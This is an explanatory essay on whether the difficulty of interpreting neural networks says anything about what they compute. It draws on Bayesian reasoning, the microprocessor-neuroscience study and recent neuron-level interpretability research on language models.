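# Does the difficulty of interpreting a model say anything about what it computes?

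## The question, and what would count as evidence

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that acquire their abilities from data rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. They recognise faces, predict the shapes of proteins and, as large language models, answer questions in prose. Their builders can seldom say in detail how a given network arrives at a given output. Some people conclude that because we cannot interpret a network, nothing inside it merits words such as "representation" or "understanding". Others reach nearly the same conclusion from the opposite premise, arguing that a network we can interpret is mere mechanism. Still others take the difficulty as a sign of depth, reasoning that a system so hard to interpret must be doing something profound. Testing any of these inferences requires some vocabulary and a rule for deciding when a fact counts as evidence.

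### Why a list of weights is not an interpretation

A network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a fixed offset, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 3 and 1, weights 2 and −1, and an offset of −1, the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 4. Neurons are arranged in layers, each layer feeding the next, and a large model has billions of weights. These weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

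Training sets a model's weights without anyone choosing them by hand. It starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

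Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe a gap between having a complete description of a network and understanding how it works. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and practitioners understand those lines well enough to teach them. After training, the network has millions of weights. Its makers have all of these weights and can use them to calculate any internal quantity or output. This amounts to a complete description, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly describes networks as mathematically "fully transparent" but largely unintelligible in terms of the things they are about.

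An interpretation is an account of a model's internal workings that others can check against the model. "This group of neurons detects wheels, and a later layer uses the result to recognise cars" is an interpretation, because an experimenter can suppress the group and see whether the model stops recognising cars. Opacity is the difficulty of finding such accounts, and it always depends on the interpreter, the method, the question and the standard of success. Lillicrap and Kording's standard is a description compact enough for a person to hold in mind. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead ask for knowledge of a network's mechanisms that lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach other practical goals such as controlling it. A network could meet this practical standard even if no description of it were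 compact enough to hold in mind.

Single neurons are an obvious place to look for an interpretation, but the results have often been untidy. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they appear to respond to several unrelated things. For a neuron to count as polysemantic, Barez and colleagues also require that intervening on its activation affect the model's behaviour concerning each of those things. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features overlap. A feature is a pattern of activity that goes with some concept, such as the colour blue. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane of the two activations, at 120 degrees to the others. Each neuron then takes part in more than one feature, which works tolerably well as long as the features seldom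 occur together. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence for it, because they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find features that do not correspond to individual neurons. It is a second network that learns to represent a model's activity using a few active features out of many. A circuit is a part of the model, including its internal connections, that researchers think produces a particular behaviour.

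### Function, algorithm and representation

The phrase "what a model computes" has at least three meanings, which are easiest to distinguish in programs that sort lists. Suppose two programs can each sort any list of numbers in ascending order. Given 7, 2, 9, 4, both return 2, 4, 7, 9. The two programs have the same function, meaning the same mapping from inputs to outputs.

One program sorts the list 7, 2, 9, 4 by selection sort, which finds the smallest item, puts it first, then finds the smallest of the rest, and so on. The other uses merge sort, which splits the list into 7, 2 and 9, 4, sorts the halves into 2, 7 and 4, 9, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. These are different algorithms, meaning different steps for carrying out a program's function. On a list of 1,000 items, selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than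 10,000.

The programs also differ in their internal states. While selection sort scans, it stores the position of the smallest item found so far, and a later step uses that position to decide which item to move. The stored position is a representation, meaning an internal state that stands for something and that the rest of the system uses as standing for it. If a programmer added a counter that recorded how many items had moved, and no other line of the program read it, the counter would carry information about the list but would not represent anything for the program.

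The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a scheme of this kind for the study of vision, and it has become standard in cognitive science. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes its three levels. The level of computational theory describes the system's goal as a transformation from inputs to outputs. The level of representations and algorithms describes how the system encodes those inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The level of implementation concerns the physical or software medium. Function belongs to the top level, although Marr also wanted to know why that transformation is the appropriate one. A theory at one level does not determine the level below. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, illustrates this with the task of choosing the option with the highest expected value, which different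 algorithms can accomplish.

Good performance therefore does not reveal how a network achieves it. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. On anglers' photos, such a model might give the same answers as one that detects fins and scales, but the two could differ on pictures of fish in open water. Models can thus agree on a test set without computing the same function. Even if they agreed on every input, they could still use different algorithms. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recall the extreme case, Ned Block's "Blockhead" of 1981, an imaginary system that mimics intelligence by looking up its replies in an enormous table.

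We know almost nothing about the middle level of a trained network, its algorithm, until somebody interprets the network. Davies and Khakzar observe that without interpretation, one can only call the vectors of activations "the representations" and a run of the network "the algorithm". Those descriptions fit every network, so they don't show how one differs from another. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests starting from the training objective, which researchers understand well, and reasoning from there to the likely behaviour of the finished system. That is a sensible way to study function, but it reveals less about the algorithm, because the objective of predicting the next token does little to determine how a model does it. A model could complete "The best pet is a" by tallying which words tend to follow that phrase, or by drawing on something more like a concept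 of pets. The dispute over whether there is "nothing there" is mostly about this middle level.

### Understanding of, by and through a model

"Understanding" can also mean three things here. Our understanding of the model is what interpretation is supposed to supply. Understanding by the model is whatever grasp the network itself has of its subject. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that such a grasp consists in seeing how the parts of a subject connect. Understanding through the model is what people learn about the world by using it.

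Understanding how a model works can help scientists understand what it models. Sharkey and colleagues reason that if a network outperforms every human-designed tool in some science, it probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. Opening up a network that predicts protein structures might then teach biologists about protein folding. Scientists can also gain understanding in other ways. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that opacity as such does not limit what scientists learn from a model. On Sullivan's account, they are limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. The same paper cites Meskhidze's case of cosmologists who use machine learning alongside simulations that are not opaque, and who gain understanding because the simulations anchor the machine learning.

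Failure to interpret a network is a fact about our understanding of it. Moving from that to a claim about the network's own understanding requires a further premise, which people usually leave unstated when they infer that there is "nothing there". *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that opacity prevents us from checking directly whether hidden units relate to aspects of the target, but grants that this does not show that they don't. The paper overstates the obstacle when it calls the rules a network has learned impossible to identify. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have worked out, after the fact, how a small language-model-style network performs modular addition. The paper's concession still holds, but it leaves open whether difficulty of interpretation makes the "nothing there" conclusion more probable.

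### When difficulty is evidence

A fact supports a hypothesis over a rival when the fact is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is. How strongly it does so depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Let A be the hypothesis that a model solves its task by a general algorithm, M the rival hypothesis that it has memorised its answers, and D the observation that it resists interpretation. Then

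P(A | D) / P(M | D) = [P(A) / P(M)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | M)]

where P(A | D) is the probability of A given D. The left side is the odds after the observation, and the first factor on the right is the odds before it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model is equally likely to use a general algorithm (A) or to have memorised (M), and there are no other possibilities. The chance that it resists interpretation is 0.8 under A and 0.9 under M. If researchers try to interpret the model and fail, the probability of A falls from 0.50 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 0.47. The failure is only weak evidence against A because it was almost as likely under A as under M.

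Whether difficulty in interpreting a model is evidence about what it computes depends on how likely that difficulty is under each of the two hypotheses being compared. People who argue from opacity rarely give either probability. Estimating them would mean applying the usual methods to networks whose workings are already known and counting how often the methods fail on each kind. The observation also needs to be stated in full, because "it resists interpretation" could describe a search that found nothing or one that found a thousand special-case rules with no unifying principle. The thousand rules would be considerably better evidence for memorisation, or something close to it, than the empty search.

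If difficulty in interpreting a model is evidence against a hypothesis, ease must be evidence for it. This is because the probability of A before anyone looks must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the illustration, interpretation succeeds with probability 0.2 under A and 0.1 under M. Success would raise the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67, and failure lowers it to about 0.47. Success has an overall chance of 0.15 and failure 0.85, and 0.15 × 0.67 + 0.85 × 0.47 is about 0.50. Success would move the estimate much further than failure does because success is the rarer result.

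Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee observed. If an accused woman fled, the accusers took her flight as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. Anyone who holds both of the inferences at the head of this section about the same hypothesis reasons the same way. They conclude that an unreadable network has no understanding because nobody can find any, and that a readable one has none because what people found is mechanism. The two results cannot both lower the probability of understanding. A critic may have separate grounds for thinking that an explained mechanism excludes understanding, but then the conclusion rests on those grounds and the outcome of the search is irrelevant. Likewise, people who treat opacity as evidence of depth have to accept that finding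 a network easy to read would be evidence against its depth.

Repeated failures can strengthen weak evidence, but how much depends on whether they are independent. Ten independent failures at the illustrative rates would lower the probability of the general algorithm to about 0.24. Ten failures with the same tools on the same enormous model are not independent, since they may share a cause unrelated to the algorithm. As another example with invented numbers, suppose current tools fail on small networks 30 per cent of the time when the network uses a general algorithm and 80 per cent of the time when it has memorised, but fail on very large networks 95 per cent of the time in both cases. Starting from even odds, a failure on a small network lowers the probability of the general algorithm to about 0.27. A failure on a very large network leaves it at 0.50, no matter how many times the attempt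 is repeated.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) shows that analysis tools can fail on a system known to be orderly. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had a complete wiring map of its 3,510 transistors and could record the voltage on every wire. When they disabled transistors one at a time, 1,565 of the removals made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining removals stopped only one game, as though the chip contained a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that reading grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any game may need. None of their analyses recovered the hierarchy of registers, adders and logic gates that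 undergraduates are taught.

With those methods, failure was likely even for an orderly design. The experiment therefore shows why the state of the tools matters when deciding what a failure is evidence of. It does not show that unreadable neural networks are orderly too, because engineers designed the chip, while the networks were produced by training. If a model's size and the state of the tools fully explain the difficulty, so that failure is equally probable under either hypothesis, the difficulty provides no further evidence about which is true. Size may itself be evidence, since a model that memorises needs somewhere to store what it has memorised, but the number of weights is known before anyone tries to interpret the model.

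## What makes a model hard to interpret

How hard a model is to interpret depends on the interpreter, the method, the question, the standard of success, the basis, and the time and computing power available. The basis is the set of units the interpreter uses to describe the network's activity, such as single neurons or combinations of them. Changing any one of these six factors can make the same model easier or harder to interpret.

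### A two-neuron example

Imagine a network that switches a building's heating on and off. Its inputs are the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and its middle layer has two neurons. The sum neuron adds the temperatures. The difference neuron subtracts the outdoor temperature from the indoor one and outputs zero if the result is negative. At 18 degrees indoors and 4 outdoors, their activations are 22 and 14.

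An interpreter who examines one neuron at a time finds that each responds to both the indoor and the outdoor temperature, and may conclude that the layer is a muddle. A change of basis separates the two temperatures, because half the sum of the activations is the indoor temperature, 18, and half their difference is the outdoor temperature, 4. A heating engineer might not need the new basis and could immediately recognise the neuron that computes the difference between the two temperatures, since a building loses heat roughly in proportion to that difference.

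How hard a model is to interpret also depends on the method. If the two temperatures rose and fell together on every recorded day, a researcher cannot tell from the recordings which one the output depends on. A researcher who can set the activations can find out, because adding 1 to both activations raises the stored indoor temperature by one degree and leaves the outdoor one unchanged. The difficulty also depends on the question. It is now easy to say what this layer stores, but it is not easy to say why training produced a sum and a difference instead of one neuron per temperature, and the finished weights may not contain the answer.

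This interpretation succeeds if it only has to be right on winter days, but not if it has to be right on every input. When it is 20 degrees indoors and 30 outdoors, the activations are 50 and 0, and the halving rule gives 25 for both temperatures. Whether the search is practical also depends on the computing budget. A layer of 10,000 neurons has almost 50 million pairs, so at a second per pair, testing them all would take one computer about 19 months and a thousand computers about 14 hours.

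Philosophers have defended some of these dependencies separately. According to Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Carlos Zednik holds that whether a model is a black box depends on whether someone asks a what, how, where or why question. Sullivan argues that it depends on the stakes, because we should demand more transparency where a mistake would do more harm. On that view, the same network could be transparent enough for sorting holiday photographs but too opaque for diagnosing cancer.

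One model can be objectively harder to interpret than another once we fix the interpreter, method, basis, question, standard and budget. Some models are probably harder under almost any realistic choice of these six. But if we know only that a model is opaque, we lack most of what we would need to draw a conclusion about its algorithm.

### Whether opacity belongs to the model or to us

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers on AI use "opacity" sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the people trying to understand it. The main philosophical definitions fall at different points between the two.

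The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced epistemic opacity in work on computer simulations. He defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if knowing them all is "impossible, given the nature of" the agent (quoted in Ratti 2026, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*). Both definitions describe a relation between a process and a knower. Ordinary opacity can end when the agent learns more, whereas essential opacity comes from a limit in the agent, so a process that is essentially opaque to humans might not be to a mind with more memory or speed. Researchers who have failed to interpret a network have shown only that it is opaque in the ordinary sense. To show that it is essentially opaque, they would need an argument that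 no human could succeed.

Even the claim that no human could interpret a model is unclear until we know what help the human may have. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, recalls a dispute over computer-aided proofs. Thomas Tymoczko claimed that humans cannot survey the computer's inferences, and Paul Teller replied that they can, with the computer's help. Beisbart favours the stricter reading, on which a person who needs a computer to draw the inferences is only part of the system that understands. Interpretability researchers use computers at nearly every step, so on this reading, whether a person understands a model depends largely on whether they can follow the final account unaided.

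Humphreys later coined the term "representational opacity" for neural networks. Ratti explains that it covers both our ignorance of how a network constructs its model of the data and the form of the resulting representations, which are implicit and distributed. A representation is implicit if an interpreter needs an inference or a transformation to find out what it refers to, and distributed if it is spread over many units. The heating network's record of the indoor temperature is both, since no single neuron holds it and an interpreter has to halve a sum to read it. Of Humphreys's three notions, this one is the most informative about the model. But it gives no reason to think the representation is absent, and how hard the transformation is to find depends on the interpreter.

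Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency, all of which describe what we know about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of how the algorithm works as a whole, not merely of which inputs produce which outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of how the program actually ran on particular hardware and data. A network's makers have the code and can log every run, so they mainly lack functional transparency.

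Florian Boge (2022) distinguishes opacity about how a network learns (h-opacity) from opacity about what it learns (w-opacity). These too are gaps in our knowledge. Training can be opaque even though, as Lillicrap and Kording note, its code is short compared with the millions of weights it produces. The code gives the rule for changing the weights, but knowing that rule is much less than understanding the course that training takes. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) point out that designers have full access to the learning process and still struggle to explain what happens in it. One puzzle is benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the noise in its training data yet does well on new data. Stein and Raidl attribute the difficulty to training's sensitivity to the random starting weights, its sensitivity to the data, and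 feedback, since each update depends on the results of earlier ones.

Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that in brains, too, the rules of development and learning may be far easier to understand than the properties they produce. If so, researchers have a reason to study learning first. The trained weights could still have an intelligible organisation even if the conjecture is right.

Jenna Burrell (2016) lists three sources of opacity: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Illiteracy concerns the audience and secrecy concerns access, so only scale and complexity are properties of the model, and even they make it opaque because of limits on what people can follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* gives the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. COMPAS is a black box because a company owns it, and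 its documentation indicates that complexity is not the obstacle. Publishing the program would remove that opacity without changing the code. Secrecy is therefore no evidence that a program lacks a mechanism, and anyone who infers from a model's opacity that it has none must show that this opacity is more informative than secrecy.

### Opacity and learning about the world

Scientists often care less about a network than about what it can teach them. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan uses a series of examples to argue that opacity limits their understanding of a phenomenon less than link uncertainty does, meaning a lack of evidence connecting the model to that phenomenon.

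Sullivan's first case is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest free square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other kind. Repeating this until no coin has to move produces a segregated board, even though coins can stay in neighbourhoods that are mostly of the other kind. The model showed how mild preferences could segregate a city. Researchers tested whether they actually do so only many years later, by comparing the model with real populations, and the evidence they found was limited. But nobody needed to know what programming language a version of the model used, or whether it ran on a computer at all.

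Sullivan accepts that a model would explain little if people knew only its inputs and outputs. Deep networks are not that opaque, in Sullivan's view, because their makers know how training works and can check roughly which parts of an input affect the output. Sullivan then compares three networks that she takes to be equally opaque:

- A network that classifies photographs of moles gives the most understanding, because dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer.
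- Deep Patient, which predicts 78 medical conditions from health records, gives less. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
- A network that guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs gives the least understanding of where orientation comes from, because it picks up grooming habits and conventions for profile pictures.

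This comparison holds opacity constant and varies the evidence, so it supports the claim that evidence matters. To show that opacity matters little, we would have to vary the opacity and hold the evidence constant. The analogy with Schelling's board is also weaker than it looks, because everyone who uses that model knows the rule that moves the coins, while users of a trained network don't know the corresponding rule.

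Beisbart makes a related point with the example of a meteorologist who trains a network on past weather and uses it to correctly predict a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm happened, the meteorologist needs a correct explanation, a justified acceptance of it and the ability to reason with it. The network provides an argument of a kind: these were the earlier conditions, later conditions depend on them in the way the network's function specifies, and so there will be a storm. The premise about the network's function mentions no law, cause or mechanism. It may break down into premises that do, but nobody can tell without knowing more about the network.

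A conventional weather simulation can be as hard to follow step by step as the network, but its programmers built it on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, so they know which laws its predictions rest on. Further evidence that the network's forecasts are accurate would lower link uncertainty, but we still wouldn't know which laws those forecasts rest on. Beisbart discusses a study in which researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on planetary orbits, but they had built Newton's second and third laws into the method.

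Beisbart has a stronger argument than Sullivan about explaining why a particular event happened. Sullivan's position is stronger for more modest kinds of understanding, and Beisbart grants that scientists can run a network on many inputs to find factors that belong in an explanation. Beisbart also allows that a network may contain an explanation that nobody has found. Beisbart's objection is about what scientists know, so it does not support the idea that there is nothing inside the network to find.

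In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation of how it works would not establish how the phenomenon works, because a model can predict outcomes by a process unlike the one that produces them. Showing that the model and the phenomenon work alike takes independent theory or experiments on the phenomenon. Scientists who want to know how something happens therefore need Sullivan's evidence even after they have interpreted the model.

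### A known mechanism that resisted the tools

Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor whose workings were already known, so they could compare the results with the right answer. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch on the relevant parts, and stores the result. It keeps numbers in small stores called registers, one of which, the accumulator, holds the results of arithmetic. The methods found a good deal, but little that an engineer would want to know.

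| Method | What it found | What it missed or wrongly suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Groups that hold a state, invert a signal or control access to registers | The groups resemble distinct cell types, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | Which transistors each game needs in order to start | 186 transistors appeared to serve a single game |
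| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong "tuning" to brightness | The five transistors on display had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products and reveal little about the flow of information |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator | In Pitfall, the test found no influence of the accumulator on the registers, although there is one |
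| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the processor uses those signals to compute |

Many of the findings in the middle column are true, but they mostly describe which things vary together or which parts a game needs, and don't explain how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one operation. They also suggest that an investigator who knows about adders could search for one directly, but that without this knowledge they would have had no reason to look. These changes are to the method and the interpreter, and the chip would stay the same.

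Anyone who argues that a system has no mechanism because the tools haven't revealed one assumes that they would have if it existed. The processor shows that this assumption is false for these tools, though it might hold for better ones.

The study also gives reason for caution about positive results. The searches for game-specific transistors and for transistors tuned to brightness both succeeded, but their results were misleading about how the chip works. A neuron that responds strongly to some property of the input may be just as misleading about how a network works.

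Jonas and Kording themselves warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains. Neural systems are analogue and far more parallel, a typical neuron has many more inputs than a transistor, and evolution does not work like a small team of designers. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that we do not know whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain as it can a microprocessor. If the brain has no such hierarchy, failing to find one is not a flaw in the method. The same could be true of a trained network. Even so, the tools did miss the chip's mechanism.

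The experiment was also narrow. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game, in which the chip only started the game and nobody played, and their six-component analysis could capture only linear relationships. A more determined effort would probably have got further. Jonas and Kording largely agree, blaming neuroscientists' current approaches rather than any inability to understand a processor.

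Interpretability researchers have some advantages over neuroscientists, since they can give a network any input, change any activation and repeat the test as often as they like. Access alone is evidently not enough, because Jonas and Kording had almost complete access to the chip and their methods still did not explain how it worked. But researchers use different tools on networks, and the chip study doesn't show how often those tools miss a mechanism that is there.

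## How far neuron-level opacity lay in the tools

In 2023, researchers could interpret almost none of the individual neurons they studied in language models. By late 2026, several teams had reported that most neurons were interpretable. The networks, the methods and the standard of success had all changed, so the increase alone doesn't show how much the earlier tools had missed. Comparisons that hold the model or its performance fixed are more informative.

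### The low scores of 2023

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A member of the team scored a sample of neurons and sparse-autoencoder features without knowing which was which. The 14-point rubric gave higher scores when the scorer had a confident, specific explanation that fitted both what activated the unit and how the unit affected the next token. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored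 0, which meant that the scorer could not form even a hypothesis about it.

A neuron can seem to have a single function if people look only at the texts that activate it most, so Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from each.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes an attempt to automate this work. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model, and scored how well each explanation accounted for the neuron's behaviour. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3 per cent, scored 0.8 or more. Cammarata, who started the project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable on the project's most generous measure.

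OpenAI warned at the time that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans and covered only the text that activated a neuron, not what the neuron then did. A neuron that is active on full stops might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help to count sentences, and a reader could not tell which from an explanation that mentions only full stops.

### Superposition and its rivals

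Many researchers already had an explanation for unreadable neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had shown that small networks can learn to overlap features when each feature is rare in the training data. If large language models do the same, a neuron combines whichever unrelated features happen not to interfere, and a list of what activates it reveals very little. Researchers would then have to disentangle the features before they could study anything else, and they trained sparse autoencoders to do that.

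However, polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, as a small example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a text is always in one of four equally common states, each calling for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. The loss is the usual one for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. If the neuron is on only for state A, the model predicts perfectly in that state and guesses among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features overlap.

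*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists possible causes of polysemanticity other than superposition, including features whose separate directions do not line up with neurons. The heating network in the previous section is an example, since it has two neurons for two features and does not need superposition.

### Cammarata's rereading of the early evidence

Cammarata helped find the evidence that persuaded many researchers of superposition, but in October 2026 argued that they had misread it. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

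In a second example, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata and other researchers took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit like it. If so, the combination carries information about cars but does not represent them for the network, much like the unread counter in the first section's sorting program.

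When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata later trained a version with architectural changes that had since become standard, keeping the network's size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it, so better tools cannot account for the whole improvement. Some of the difficulty was in the model itself, but it came from a fixable fault in how the deep layers learned and was not necessary for recognising images.

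Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated things to share a neuron, the smallest versions should have shown the most sharing of this kind, but they didn't. This is good evidence against superposition in these networks, though it may not apply to language models, which have far more to store.

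Cammarata thinks much of the remaining mixture comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new triggers related to its existing ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last triggers would seem unrelated to someone who hadn't seen the step between them. But a person can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps, so the idea needs a comparison showing that random sets of triggers are harder to connect. Watching neurons during training helps, because the intermediate steps then have to appear in the right order.

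For language models, Cammarata gives rough figures from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The figures depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes, what counts as one job, and which tool is used. One tool analysed only the preceding text, so it listed several unrelated jobs for a Titanic neuron and missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

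### Testing the neurons of language models

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up co-author Cammarata's essay with more systematic tests. The tests were on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This is a reason to describe neurons mainly by their strong activations, which Bricken and colleagues had declined to do. But the difference between the two approaches may be smaller than it looks. Each of Bricken and colleagues' 11 intervals covered an equal range of activation strength, whatever number of activations fell within it. If 97 per cent of a neuron's activations are below a fifth of its maximum, eight of those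 intervals lie entirely above the 97th percentile, where Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence. A more lenient choice of activations is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise since 2023.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into distinct roles, or "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest, but some really were polysemantic. The study also includes baselines for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons. Neurons are a privileged basis only to the extent that they do better than these baselines. The comparison is necessary because flexible methods can find apparent order in almost anything. Sparse autoencoders, for example, extract some readable features even from networks with shuffled weights.

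In the last set of tests, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and another model used the descriptions to make predictions:

- It could tell whether a neuron would be active in a passage, as against random text, with 95 per cent accuracy.
- When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted its predicted strong activations, they recovered 73 per cent of the damage that the test allowed them to repair.
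- It could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the least impressive because random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "American places" would distinguish most passages about Colorado from random text, but not from passages about Utah. The third result is harder to achieve with a vague description, since the texts are new and must outdo the best texts in a very large collection.

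Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached similar conclusions at Anthropic by examining what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is active both on a question about password-cracking software and on one about who wrote the Gospels. It looks clearly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, for John the Ripper in the first and John the Evangelist in the second. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

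Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This standard is more lenient than requiring a neuron to have only one role, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts at different times and still meet it. The "John" neuron might count as polysemantic under the definition in the first section, since intervening on it could affect answers about both software and scripture. But "it adds John" is a short and accurate description of what the neuron does. The neuron is simple, and it looked complicated because the older question was about its inputs.

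They also examined the objection that models spread facts over many neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a distributed fact can still have parts that people can interpret.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Someone who judges interpretability by practical usefulness would call these neurons fairly readable, but would still prefer another tool for some jobs.

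### Comparisons that hold something fixed

The figures from 2023 and 2026 come from different models, and different people or programs judged them by different rubrics, so the difference between the figures doesn't isolate the effect of better tools. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it keeps the model and the task fixed and changes only the method.

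Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that controls this preference, and tested a candidate circuit C in two ways. For faithfulness, they froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activation and measured how much of the preference survived:

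faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the preference for the correct verb, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with all the units frozen. Completeness uses the same formula with everything outside the circuit in place of C. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it preserves the whole preference by itself, and a completeness of 0, because none of the preference remains without it.

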